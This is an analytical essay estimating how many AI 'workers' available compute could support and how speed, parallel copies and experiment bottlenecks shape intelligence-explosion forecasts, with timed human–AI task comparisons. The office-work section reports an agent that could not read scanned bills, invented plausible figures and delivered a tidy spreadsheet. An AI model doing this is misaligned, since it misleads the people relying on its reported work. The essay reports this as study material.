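By May 2026, Epoch AI had a better way to estimate supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate. Customers had about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, making up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second.

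Epoch first calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and move the data, then adjusted the result to fit 111 measured runs of a closely related model. The adjustment lowered the estimate for one rack of 72 GB200 chips from a theoretical rate of more than 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

The estimate for the world's chips was between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the prompts. The chips could write 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of a long coding session. Longer inputs slow the chips because they have to process the input first, and then read a longer history from memory for every token they write.

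Epoch didn't convert these totals into workers. The table does so with the two measures of a working day from its 2025 post.

| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 to 650 million |
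| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 5 to 54 million |

The same chips can thus supply 5 million workers or 7 billion, and the larger figure exceeds the world's working-age population. The lower rows fit AI workers better, because an agent that spends hours on a project builds up a long history. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, though, because Epoch assumes that the chips process all 128,000 tokens of input afresh for each request, while a real agent can store most of its history between steps.

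Estimates of how many AI workers a company already has depend heavily on the definition of a worker. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. By the thinking-speed measure, that output equals about four digital workers per employee, or some 350,000 across the company. The METR measure gives between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter workers per employee, or as few as 11,000 in total.

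### The inputs that move the answer most

Published headcounts differ mainly because of a few assumptions, some of which matter far more than others. The table shows how much the count changes when one input varies across the values above and the rest stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Change in the headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a day's work | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| Length of the prompt | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40-fold |
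| OpenAI's daily output in 2025, from its chips | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 10-fold |
| The brain's operations per second | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10-fold |
| Human thinking rate | 100 to 800 tokens per minute | 8-fold |
| Hours in a worker's year | 2,000 to 8,760 | 4.4-fold |

Prompt length has the widest range in the table, but an analyst who knows what kind of work the agents do can narrow it. The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate and can be much higher than 8 million. When a model fails at a task however long it tries, the headcount for that task is zero.

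Analysts also have to count the same kind of token in the total supply and in a worker's daily use. Epoch's figure of 19 trillion covers only tokens that the model generates, whereas most of an agent's tokens are input, often the same files read repeatedly. SemiAnalysis' examples of analyst work with Claude Opus 4.7 suggest 7 to 30 million tokens for an eight-hour day, input and output together. Dividing 19 trillion by those totals gives only about 0.6 to 2.7 million workers. If the agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, as Epoch assumes for Meta, a day's work takes only about 0.3 to 1.2 million output tokens, and the estimate rises to between 16 and 70 million workers.

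Forecasts for later years also assume how much computing a future model will need per token, and this assumption can affect the result more than everything in the table. One essay on the first generation of human-level AI started from an estimate that OpenAI was generating about 9 million tokens per second in 2024, enough for 675,000 workers at 13.3 tokens per second, and supposed that a company in 2030 would have 9,000 times as much computing power. If the 2030 model needs no more computing per token than GPT-4, the company can run 6.1 billion workers. If computing per token rises as fast as computing power, it can still run only 675,000. Under the scaling rule that Steinhardt used, computing per token rises with the square root of training compute, and the company can run about 64 million. Aschenbrenner assumed that computing per token would stay constant, citing as evidence that GPT-4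 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release.

The uncertainty matters less if the number of AI workers grows quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a year's growth in computing and efficiency would allow 25 times as many copies, if developers spent all of it on running more copies of equal ability. At that rate, the 33-fold disagreement about a day's work equals about 13 months of growth. Epoch AI expects token supply for a model of fixed size to grow only 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate the disagreement equals nearly three years of growth.

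## Why faster thinking and more copies are not interchangeable

A million AI copies working at human speed write as many tokens as 10,000 copies working at 100 times human speed, so the two workforces are equal in a headcount based on tokens. They are also roughly equal at translating a million unrelated documents. Research is different because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra copies can't shorten such a sequence, and copies that work at the same time often repeat each other's work. Extra speed doesn't cause repetition, but it shortens only the thinking, and researchers also spend much of a project waiting.

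### The parallelisation penalty

Growth economists call the loss from duplicated work "stepping on toes", and their standard formula for it goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. N researchers working on the same problem at once count as N^λ researchers, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no loss, while at λ = 0.5 a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

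If each researcher also thinks s times as fast as a person, the formula becomes:

rate of progress = s × N^λ

Dean's forecast for early 2027 has 300,000 copies running at about 20 times human speed. Running 6 million copies at human speed could produce the same number of tokens. With λ = 0.5, the fast copies' rate of progress is proportional to 20 × √300,000, or about 10,950, and the slow copies' rate to √6,000,000, or about 2,450. The fast copies therefore make progress about 4.5 times as quickly.

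This assumes that speed increases each worker's output proportionally, so that a copy running 20 times as fast as a person does 20 days of a person's research in one day. That is the most favorable assumption for speed, and it fails whenever the copy has to wait for something.

The advantage also depends on λ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, which would cut the advantage from 4.5 to 2.1. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* uses 0.4, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, which they believe came from studies of software engineering. That would raise the advantage to 6.

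The penalty could be larger or smaller for AI copies than for human teams. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects copies to be easier to coordinate because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

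Trammell's main complaint is that N^λ has no ceiling. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the workforce doubles the rate of progress, whether the workforce is 40 or 40 billion. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, installing and testing. Better tools could raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. But engineers would first have to develop the simulator, which is a research project with its own ceiling.

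I doubt that a fixed λ would hold if the number of researchers jumped from thousands to millions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the related doubt that a growing population of AI researchers would probably split up the easily divided tasks first, leaving each new batch of copies with work that is harder to share.

### 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months

The penalty affects how to read Steinhardt's forecast that a model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. It would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours to do that much in the same time, close to the entire labour force of Germany. The comparison is fair for work that divides cleanly, such as checking millions of separate files for a known type of bug.

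Steinhardt assumed that each copy runs at five times human speed, so each does one year of thinking in 2.4 months. The total of 1.8 million years comes from 1.8 million copies doing this side by side. It doesn't mean that the model could do in 2.4 months what a single scientist would do in 1.8 million years. A series of discoveries that would take one person ten years, with each discovery depending on the last, would take one of these copies two years, however many others were running.

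Most research falls between the two cases. Compared with a laboratory of 1,000 people who also worked nonstop, the copies would do 9,000 times as much work by headcount. At λ = 0.5, they would make progress about 210 times as fast, still assuming they never had to wait.

### The best speed for a fixed set of chips

So far the comparison has held total tokens equal, but an operator who wants faster copies has to accept fewer tokens in total. Whether the extra speed is worth the lost tokens depends on λ. The table applies the formula to three of Dean's settings for 1,000 chips. The middle row scales down Dean's figure of 300,000 copies, which is for 4,000 chips. Each figure is the rate of progress relative to the slowest setting.

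| Copies and speed | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 at 45 tokens per second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 at 230 tokens per second | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 at 1,350 tokens per second | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The middle setting is better than the slowest one unless λ is above about 0.92. Moving from the middle setting to the fastest helps only if the penalty is very harsh, because the operator gives up 74 of every 75 copies for a sixfold gain in speed.

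Steinhardt's k² rule gives a similar answer. Under the rule, an operator who makes each copy k² times as fast can run only 1/k³ as many, so progress changes by a factor of k^(2 − 3λ). Extra speed therefore increases progress only if λ is below two-thirds. A company that accepted the λ of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would run more copies, while one that believed λ was 0.5 would choose speed.

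### Time that thinking cannot shorten

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 50 thinking and 50 waiting for models to train. If they thought 50 times as fast, the thinking would take one day and the project 51 days, so it would finish slightly less than twice as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of the elapsed time and becomes s times as fast, then:

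overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If that part took a fraction f of the original running time and now runs s times faster, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), however large s becomes.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 5 times as fast | 20 times | 50 times | Unlimited |
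|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 17 | 34 | 100 |

Whether AI thinks 20 or 50 times as fast as people hardly matters if thinking takes up half the time a task requires, but it matters a great deal if thinking takes up 99%, as it might in parts of mathematics.

In AI research, experiments and training runs take up much of the remaining time. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that some calculations within each experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Shortening a single experiment requires faster chips or some other technical advance. Collecting data can also take time that no amount of thinking can shorten, as when a company needs to see how customers use a product for a month. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data as a possible bottleneck, along with human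 labour and three uses of computing power: experiments, training new models and running existing ones.

People who have to approve or check the work can cause the same kind of delay. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) discusses a study of AI coding tools that found extra AI-written code is a very poor substitute for human review. The post compares code to tyres and review to chassis. A factory that makes tyres a hundred times as fast doesn't produce more cars unless it also makes more chassis.

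The formula takes f from how people work now, but a company with fast AI researchers would work differently. The AI researchers could plan the next experiment while the current one runs, or spend a week's worth of thought on a design that a person would settle in an hour. A good enough design might make several later experiments unnecessary. The limit of 1 ÷ (1 − f) therefore applies to speeding up an existing plan, but fast AI researchers may find a better plan.

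### How takeoff models treat speed and copies

Takeoff models are sets of equations that forecast how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most of them build on Jones's growth model, in which progress depends on research effort and also slows as ideas get harder to find. A second number, β (beta), measures how quickly that happens. In the notation of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, technology grows at a rate proportional to:

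(number of researchers)^λ × (level of technology)^−β

That paper works through a case where the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year. After a decade there are almost 10 million times as many, but technology has advanced by only a little over 300 years of ordinary progress, an average of about 30 times the usual pace. The parallelisation penalty explains part of the gap between researcher growth and progress, and β explains most of the rest.

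Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can do twice as much research. The level of technology and the number of researchers then rise together, so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Tom Davidson called the accelerating case a "software-only singularity". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, writes the condition for acceleration as λ/β > 1 and calls the model highly simplistic. Halving λ halves this ratio, so the penalty can determine whether growth speeds up at all.

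These equations usually have no separate term for serial speed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates how many copies the chips can run, adds them to the human staff and applies λ to the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures AI labour in researcher-equivalents and applies λ in the same way. If a company used an efficiency gain to double the speed of its copies instead of their number, both models would apply the full duplication penalty, even though the number of workers had not changed.

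This could matter a good deal for Tadepalli's results. Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough and to become efficient quickly enough at the tasks it already does. The first condition looks likely to hold. For the second, the central estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. If λ is 0.75 and a company could take all its efficiency gains as speed, the 1.07 would rise to about 1.4, before any allowance for waiting.

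Tadepalli also objects to treating weak researchers as fractions of strong ones. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so do I. The same objection applies to speed, since a first-year student with a thousand years to think might still not produce Radford's ideas.

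*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* treats speed separately from staff numbers in a thought experiment about three companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fifth of the staff, none of them better than NormalCorp's median, and a fiftieth of the time, but it can use the same total computing power in that time. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, all of them world-class and working 50 times as fast. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would make progress at least 10 times as fast as SlowCorp. Its argument is that AutomatedCorp's speedup over NormalCorp should be at least as large, with a guess of 20 times.

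AutomatedCorp represents 200,000 AI copies working at 50 times human speed, numbers close to those in AI 2027. The 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination, so each copy thinks at most 17 times as fast as a person.

The guess of 20 is much lower than the simple formula gives. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times the staff multiplies effective labour by about 5, and multiplying that by the speed gives about 240. Most of the difference comes from experiments, because AutomatedCorp has no more chips than NormalCorp. If labour and computing power contribute equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each, 240 times the labour gives about 15 times the progress.

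One commenter thought 10 more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Another objected to the comparison with SlowCorp, which would have 625,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for each researcher and no time to finish an ordinary training run. SlowCorp would do badly today because researchers developed their methods for a very different balance of people and chips. Its poor performance doesn't show how much AutomatedCorp would gain, particularly once AutomatedCorp had time to develop methods that suited it.

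### Whether experiments set the limit

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea will improve a model until they test it, and tests use computing power. If a company's chips are already busy, extra AI researchers may only add to the queue of tests. Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to describe how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

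Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for AI research on a fixed set of chips, assuming that labour and computing power matter equally at the start. The table converts Forethought's parameter into elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
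| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law with half the time spent thinking. The elasticity of 0.71, which Epoch AI used to argue that a software explosion could soon fizzle out, comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Small changes in the elasticity have enormous effects when it is near 1, so a forecaster would need to know it very precisely.

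Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computing power and staff substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying a lot more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above the level at which a ceiling appears.

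Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts the number of experiments near the size of a leading model instead of raw computing power. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as the leading models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. With an elasticity that low, an explosion is possible in their model only if ideas get easier to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

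We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true share changed. The first estimate uses the same assumption but depends on it less.

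Forethought doubts that large experiments are essential. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years, but AI software has kept improving. Researchers may learn enough from small experiments, which need less compute as algorithms improve. Forethought also warns against using elasticities estimated in other industries, because the ratio of workers to machines there typically varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude.

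*Slow corporations* makes a similar argument from history. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in roughly the 12 years to 2025, far faster than the workforce. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard limit in that time. I think this is strong evidence against the lowest elasticities in the table when the input is raw computing power. It is weaker evidence when the input is large experiments, since their number changed much less.

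Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, with a ceiling of 30 times today's pace or higher. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. Even with no ceiling, scarce computing power can prevent an intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 but gives computing power two-thirds of the weight. This cuts the estimated returns to AI research to about a third, below the threshold for self-sustaining growth.

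### Getting more from each experiment

A lab with a fixed number of chips can still progress faster if its researchers choose better experiments. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would advance if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times as fast. There is now some experimental evidence as well.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental research taste, meaning how well AI models and people plan experiments. The eight test problems came from AI research, such as choosing training data. Each participant, human or AI, decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran everyone's code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within a total of 120 hours. Thinking didn't count towards the 40 hours, so a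 fast thinker could consider many more options before each experiment.

The comparison used the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. These attempts needed the chip for 2.3 times as long as Claude Opus 5.5 to do equally well. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be small. The problems gave quick, clear feedback, which much research doesn't.

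Suppose the same gain applied to the project with 50 days of thinking and 50 days of experiments. Thinking 50 times as fast would shorten the project from 100 days to 51, and no further increase in thinking speed alone could take it below 50. If the project also needed 2.3 times less experiment time, it would take about 23 days, an overall speed-up of 4.4.

The factor of 2.3 is a saving in time on one chip, and a company couldn't get the same benefit by buying 2.3 times as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that extra time lets a researcher use each experiment's results to plan the next, whereas extra chips only add experiments to the current round. Running more experiments side by side therefore doesn't replace running them in sequence, and the same is true of researchers' work.

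The AI Futures Model, a forecast from the group behind AI 2027, treats research taste as a separate input. One of its scenarios is a "taste-only singularity", in which AI systems keep accelerating progress through better research judgement alone. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how quickly taste is improving into the model, the probability of this scenario rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the saving in chip time will keep doubling every three months, as it has since December 2025, and that the same trend will apply to research at leading companies. The quality of the AI models' final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

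## Timed comparisons of people and AI on the same tasks

Dividing a person's time on a task by an AI system's time on the same task gives a speed ratio without any assumption about how much thought a token contains. Published timings give ratios from about 0.02, where the AI takes 50 times as long as the person, to about 100. Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks, but researchers also start and stop the clock at different points, and some of the times are for incorrect work.

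### Office work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed people and AI agents on the same 16 computer tasks, such as matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page. For each task they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software they liked, including AI tools. Four AI agents also attempted each task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on two different models. In total, there were 48 human attempts and 64 agent attempts.

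Across all the tasks, the agents took 88.6% less time than the people. An agent that gives up early looks fast, so Wang and colleagues also compared only the tasks that both sides completed. The saving was then 88.3%, or about 7 minutes of agent time for each hour of human time, which is a speed ratio of 8.5. Giving up early therefore explains almost none of the difference. (The paper's introduction mentions savings of up to 96.6%, but that figure is the reduction in actions, not in time.)

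The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, while people mostly worked by hand in spreadsheets and design software. A short program can clean a whole spreadsheet in one action, which probably explains much of the agents' speed.

The agents' work was also worse, with success rates 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a tidy spreadsheet. People sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

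About a quarter of the human attempts involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but people who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. These figures are weak evidence because they come from only about nine and three attempts, respectively. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the people who handed over the whole task were less skilled to begin with.

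Dividing the work between a person and Manus did better in one demonstration. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate to the right files. When a person fetched the files first, Manus completed the analysis. The job took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone, which made the pair about 3.2 times as fast.

### Professional work and the time to check it

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, gives a much larger ratio. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn examples of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it reported that leading models could do the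 tasks about 100 times as fast as the experts, or about four minutes for a seven-hour task.

Only the models were timed in this comparison. The human times are experts' estimates of how long each task would take. The figure of 100 also covers only the model's running time, not the time somebody spends writing a complete request, reading the result, and repairing or replacing it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the models received the full context in the prompt, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is.

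Checking a model's work can take longer than the model took to produce it. Experts graded 220 of the tasks by comparing human and AI work without knowing which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose an expert asks for one draft, reviews it, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task unaided. If p is the share of drafts that are good enough, the average time is:

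total time = model's time + review time + (1 − p) × expert's own time

If the model takes four minutes, the review takes an hour, the expert takes seven hours to do the task alone, and 47.6% of drafts are good enough (p), the average total is about 4 hours 44 minutes, which makes the expert 1.5 times as fast as without the model. A model ten times as fast would save less than four minutes, but one whose drafts were good enough 90% of the time would make the expert about 4 times as fast. If fewer than about 15% of drafts were good enough, using the model would slow the expert down.

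The estimate could be too low. The graders read at least two products for each comparison, so checking a single draft should take less than an hour, and an expert could repair a poor draft instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled several arrangements of this kind, including one where the expert asks for more drafts before giving up on the model. They concluded that the models could save experts time and money, but the savings depend much more on the quality of the drafts than on the model's speed.

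### Using a computer through its screen

Agents lose most or all of their speed advantage when they have to use a mouse and keyboard. OSWorld, the standard test of this ability, consists of everyday tasks on a real desktop. The agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and receives another screenshot.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) examined two agents on 39 of these tasks and found that they took many minutes to do things people do in a few. Most of the delay came from calls to the language model, which an agent may make at every step. Agents also took more steps than they needed to. Among 16 agents, the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the routes people had worked out for the same tasks.

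*OSExpert* (2026) reports times for both human experts and AI agents on a harder set of tasks. The experts averaged between 11 and 48 seconds, depending on the type of task. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, a model specialised for this kind of work, averaged between 240 and 361 seconds, or 6 to 26 times as long. Across all the agents tested, tasks took about 5 to 50 times as long as they took the experts, which gives speed ratios between 0.2 and 0.02. The agents typically made a new plan after every change on the screen and then took a single action.

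But Computer-Use-Preview completed only 4% of the tasks of one type and none of the tasks of the other five types, so its times are mostly how long it took to fail. They are little evidence of how fast a competent agent would be.

More recent agents are much quicker. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed current models on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld as a whole. The times run from when the agent received its instructions to when it finished or reached a limit, and exclude setting up the computer and scoring the result. Over five repeats of the test, GPT-6 Astra at its low effort setting scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds per task. The usual human reference score on OSWorld is 72.4%.

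The study didn't time people, so it doesn't give a speed ratio. But if a typical OSWorld task takes a person two or three minutes, Astra is now between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, Astra at high effort scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes per task.

Astra saves time by sending several actions in one round when it doesn't need to see the screen between them. At low effort, it averaged 5.9 rounds per task and about 15 seconds per round. At its highest effort setting, when Aggarwal and colleagues allowed it only one action per round, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds and its score stayed the same.

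### Tasks that don't wait

In most tests, the task doesn't change while the AI thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks that keep changing, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one task, the player has to win an auction before bidding closes, and in another, the player steers a moving snake towards five apples. A slow answer can fail even if it would have been right a few seconds earlier.

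Tang and colleagues ran the tasks under three different clocks:

- The wall clock lets the task continue for as long as the model takes to respond.
- The paused clock freezes the task while the model thinks.
- The token clock moves the task forward by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, however fast the hardware is.

Under the token clock, a model that writes 640 tokens before acting loses ten seconds, however fast its chip is. This separates delays caused by slow hardware from delays caused by thinking too long.

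Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, completed 70% of the tasks when they paused while it reasoned, 30% under the token clock and 14% under the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24% under the same conditions. Faster hardware would therefore help, but these models would still fail many tasks by thinking for too long at the wrong moment. More reasoning improved the results of all six models tested when the task paused, and had mixed effects when it didn't. Speed alone wasn't enough either, since Jev 1.13 responded in less than a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

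GPT-6 Astra did best when timed by the wall clock. It succeeded in 44% of its attempts and completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Twenty-seven people recruited online attempted the same tasks with a mouse and keyboard, five people per task.

| | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | People |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 52.2% | 7.3% |
| Games | 31.7% | 72.0% |
| All 50 tasks (people's figure calculated) | 44% | about 33% |

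Astra's overall lead depends on the mix of tasks. If there had been 20 web tasks and 30 games, instead of 30 web tasks and 20 games, people would have led by about 46% to 40%.

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. By that measure, the agents ran at 0.08 to 0.3 times human speed. The set-up contributed to the gap, because the models received one picture per second while people watched the screen continuously. On the web tasks, people probably spent most of their time reading unfamiliar rules, which a model can take in almost at once. So the same model understood the task faster than people did but reacted more slowly.

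### Longer runs and better results

A longer run doesn't necessarily contain more useful thinking. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 image analysis tasks from published biology studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through a time-lapse film. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the benchmark scored the output from 0 to 1 against the original study's results.

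Runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5. Part of this gap arises because some tasks were harder than others. On a harder task, measuring tiny spots in three-dimensional images, the agents' median times ranged from 19 minutes to two hours, and no agent had an average score above 0.05. On an easier task, counting cells, most agents took about ten minutes or less, and the best did well.

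A fairer test compares runs of the same task. Within each task, the average scores of the shortest third and the longest third of runs differed by only 0.03. Pan and colleagues also looked at the 70 cases in which one agent's three attempts at a task had noticeably different scores. The longest attempt was the best in 20 of them, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Extra time therefore didn't improve these runs, but it didn't clearly make them worse.

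For the same reason, an agent's running time doesn't measure how much human thinking it replaces. An agent that spends an hour on a task may have spent most of it repeating a mistake. In *cua-speedrun*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview at low reasoning effort kept trying to enter text into a spreadsheet with key combinations that didn't work. Raising the effort to medium raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut its average time from 492 to 268 seconds, because it took 32.5 steps per task instead of 56.

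More effort doesn't always raise the score. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the same tasks at both low and medium effort, but took about twice as long at medium.

### Why a time horizon is not a speed

The best-known measure that combines AI and human working time is METR's time horizon, which people often mistake for a measure of speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it using 170 tasks that both people and AI agents attempted. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which its success rate is 50%.

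An agent's running time doesn't affect its time horizon unless the agent reaches METR's limit for a run. If a company moves a model to hardware that generates tokens twice as fast, the model will finish its tasks sooner and its speed ratio will rise, but its time horizon will stay the same. A new model could also have a much longer time horizon than the last one without being faster at any task.

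METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In an earlier note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon of 20 hours, for example, would not mean that a model can work alone for 20 hours, or that it needs 20 hours to do a task that takes a person that long.

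A long task in METR's sense is serial, such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could divide them up.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the agent's set-up. It attributes the advantage largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and they have less to look up. They also write code faster.

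For illustration, if "several times" means five, an agent that succeeded at a 20-hour task would finish it in four hours. But METR made the statement about an older set of tasks, on which it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The ratio could be quite different for longer tasks.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

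Some of the tasks in the November update have no speed ratio so far. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful, so there is no time for a successful AI attempt to compare with a person's.

### Speed ratios by task

The table lists the ratios in order. A ratio of 1 means the AI and the person take the same time. The rows labelled as a person working with AI compare that person's time with that of someone working alone.

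| Task | Source | What the clock covers | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex desktop tasks, by mouse and keyboard | *OSExpert* | Whole attempt, successful or not | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| One action in a live game | Tang and colleagues | Gap between actions | 0.08 to 0.3 |
| Everyday desktop tasks, 2025 agents | *OSWorld-Human* | Whole attempt | Below 1 |
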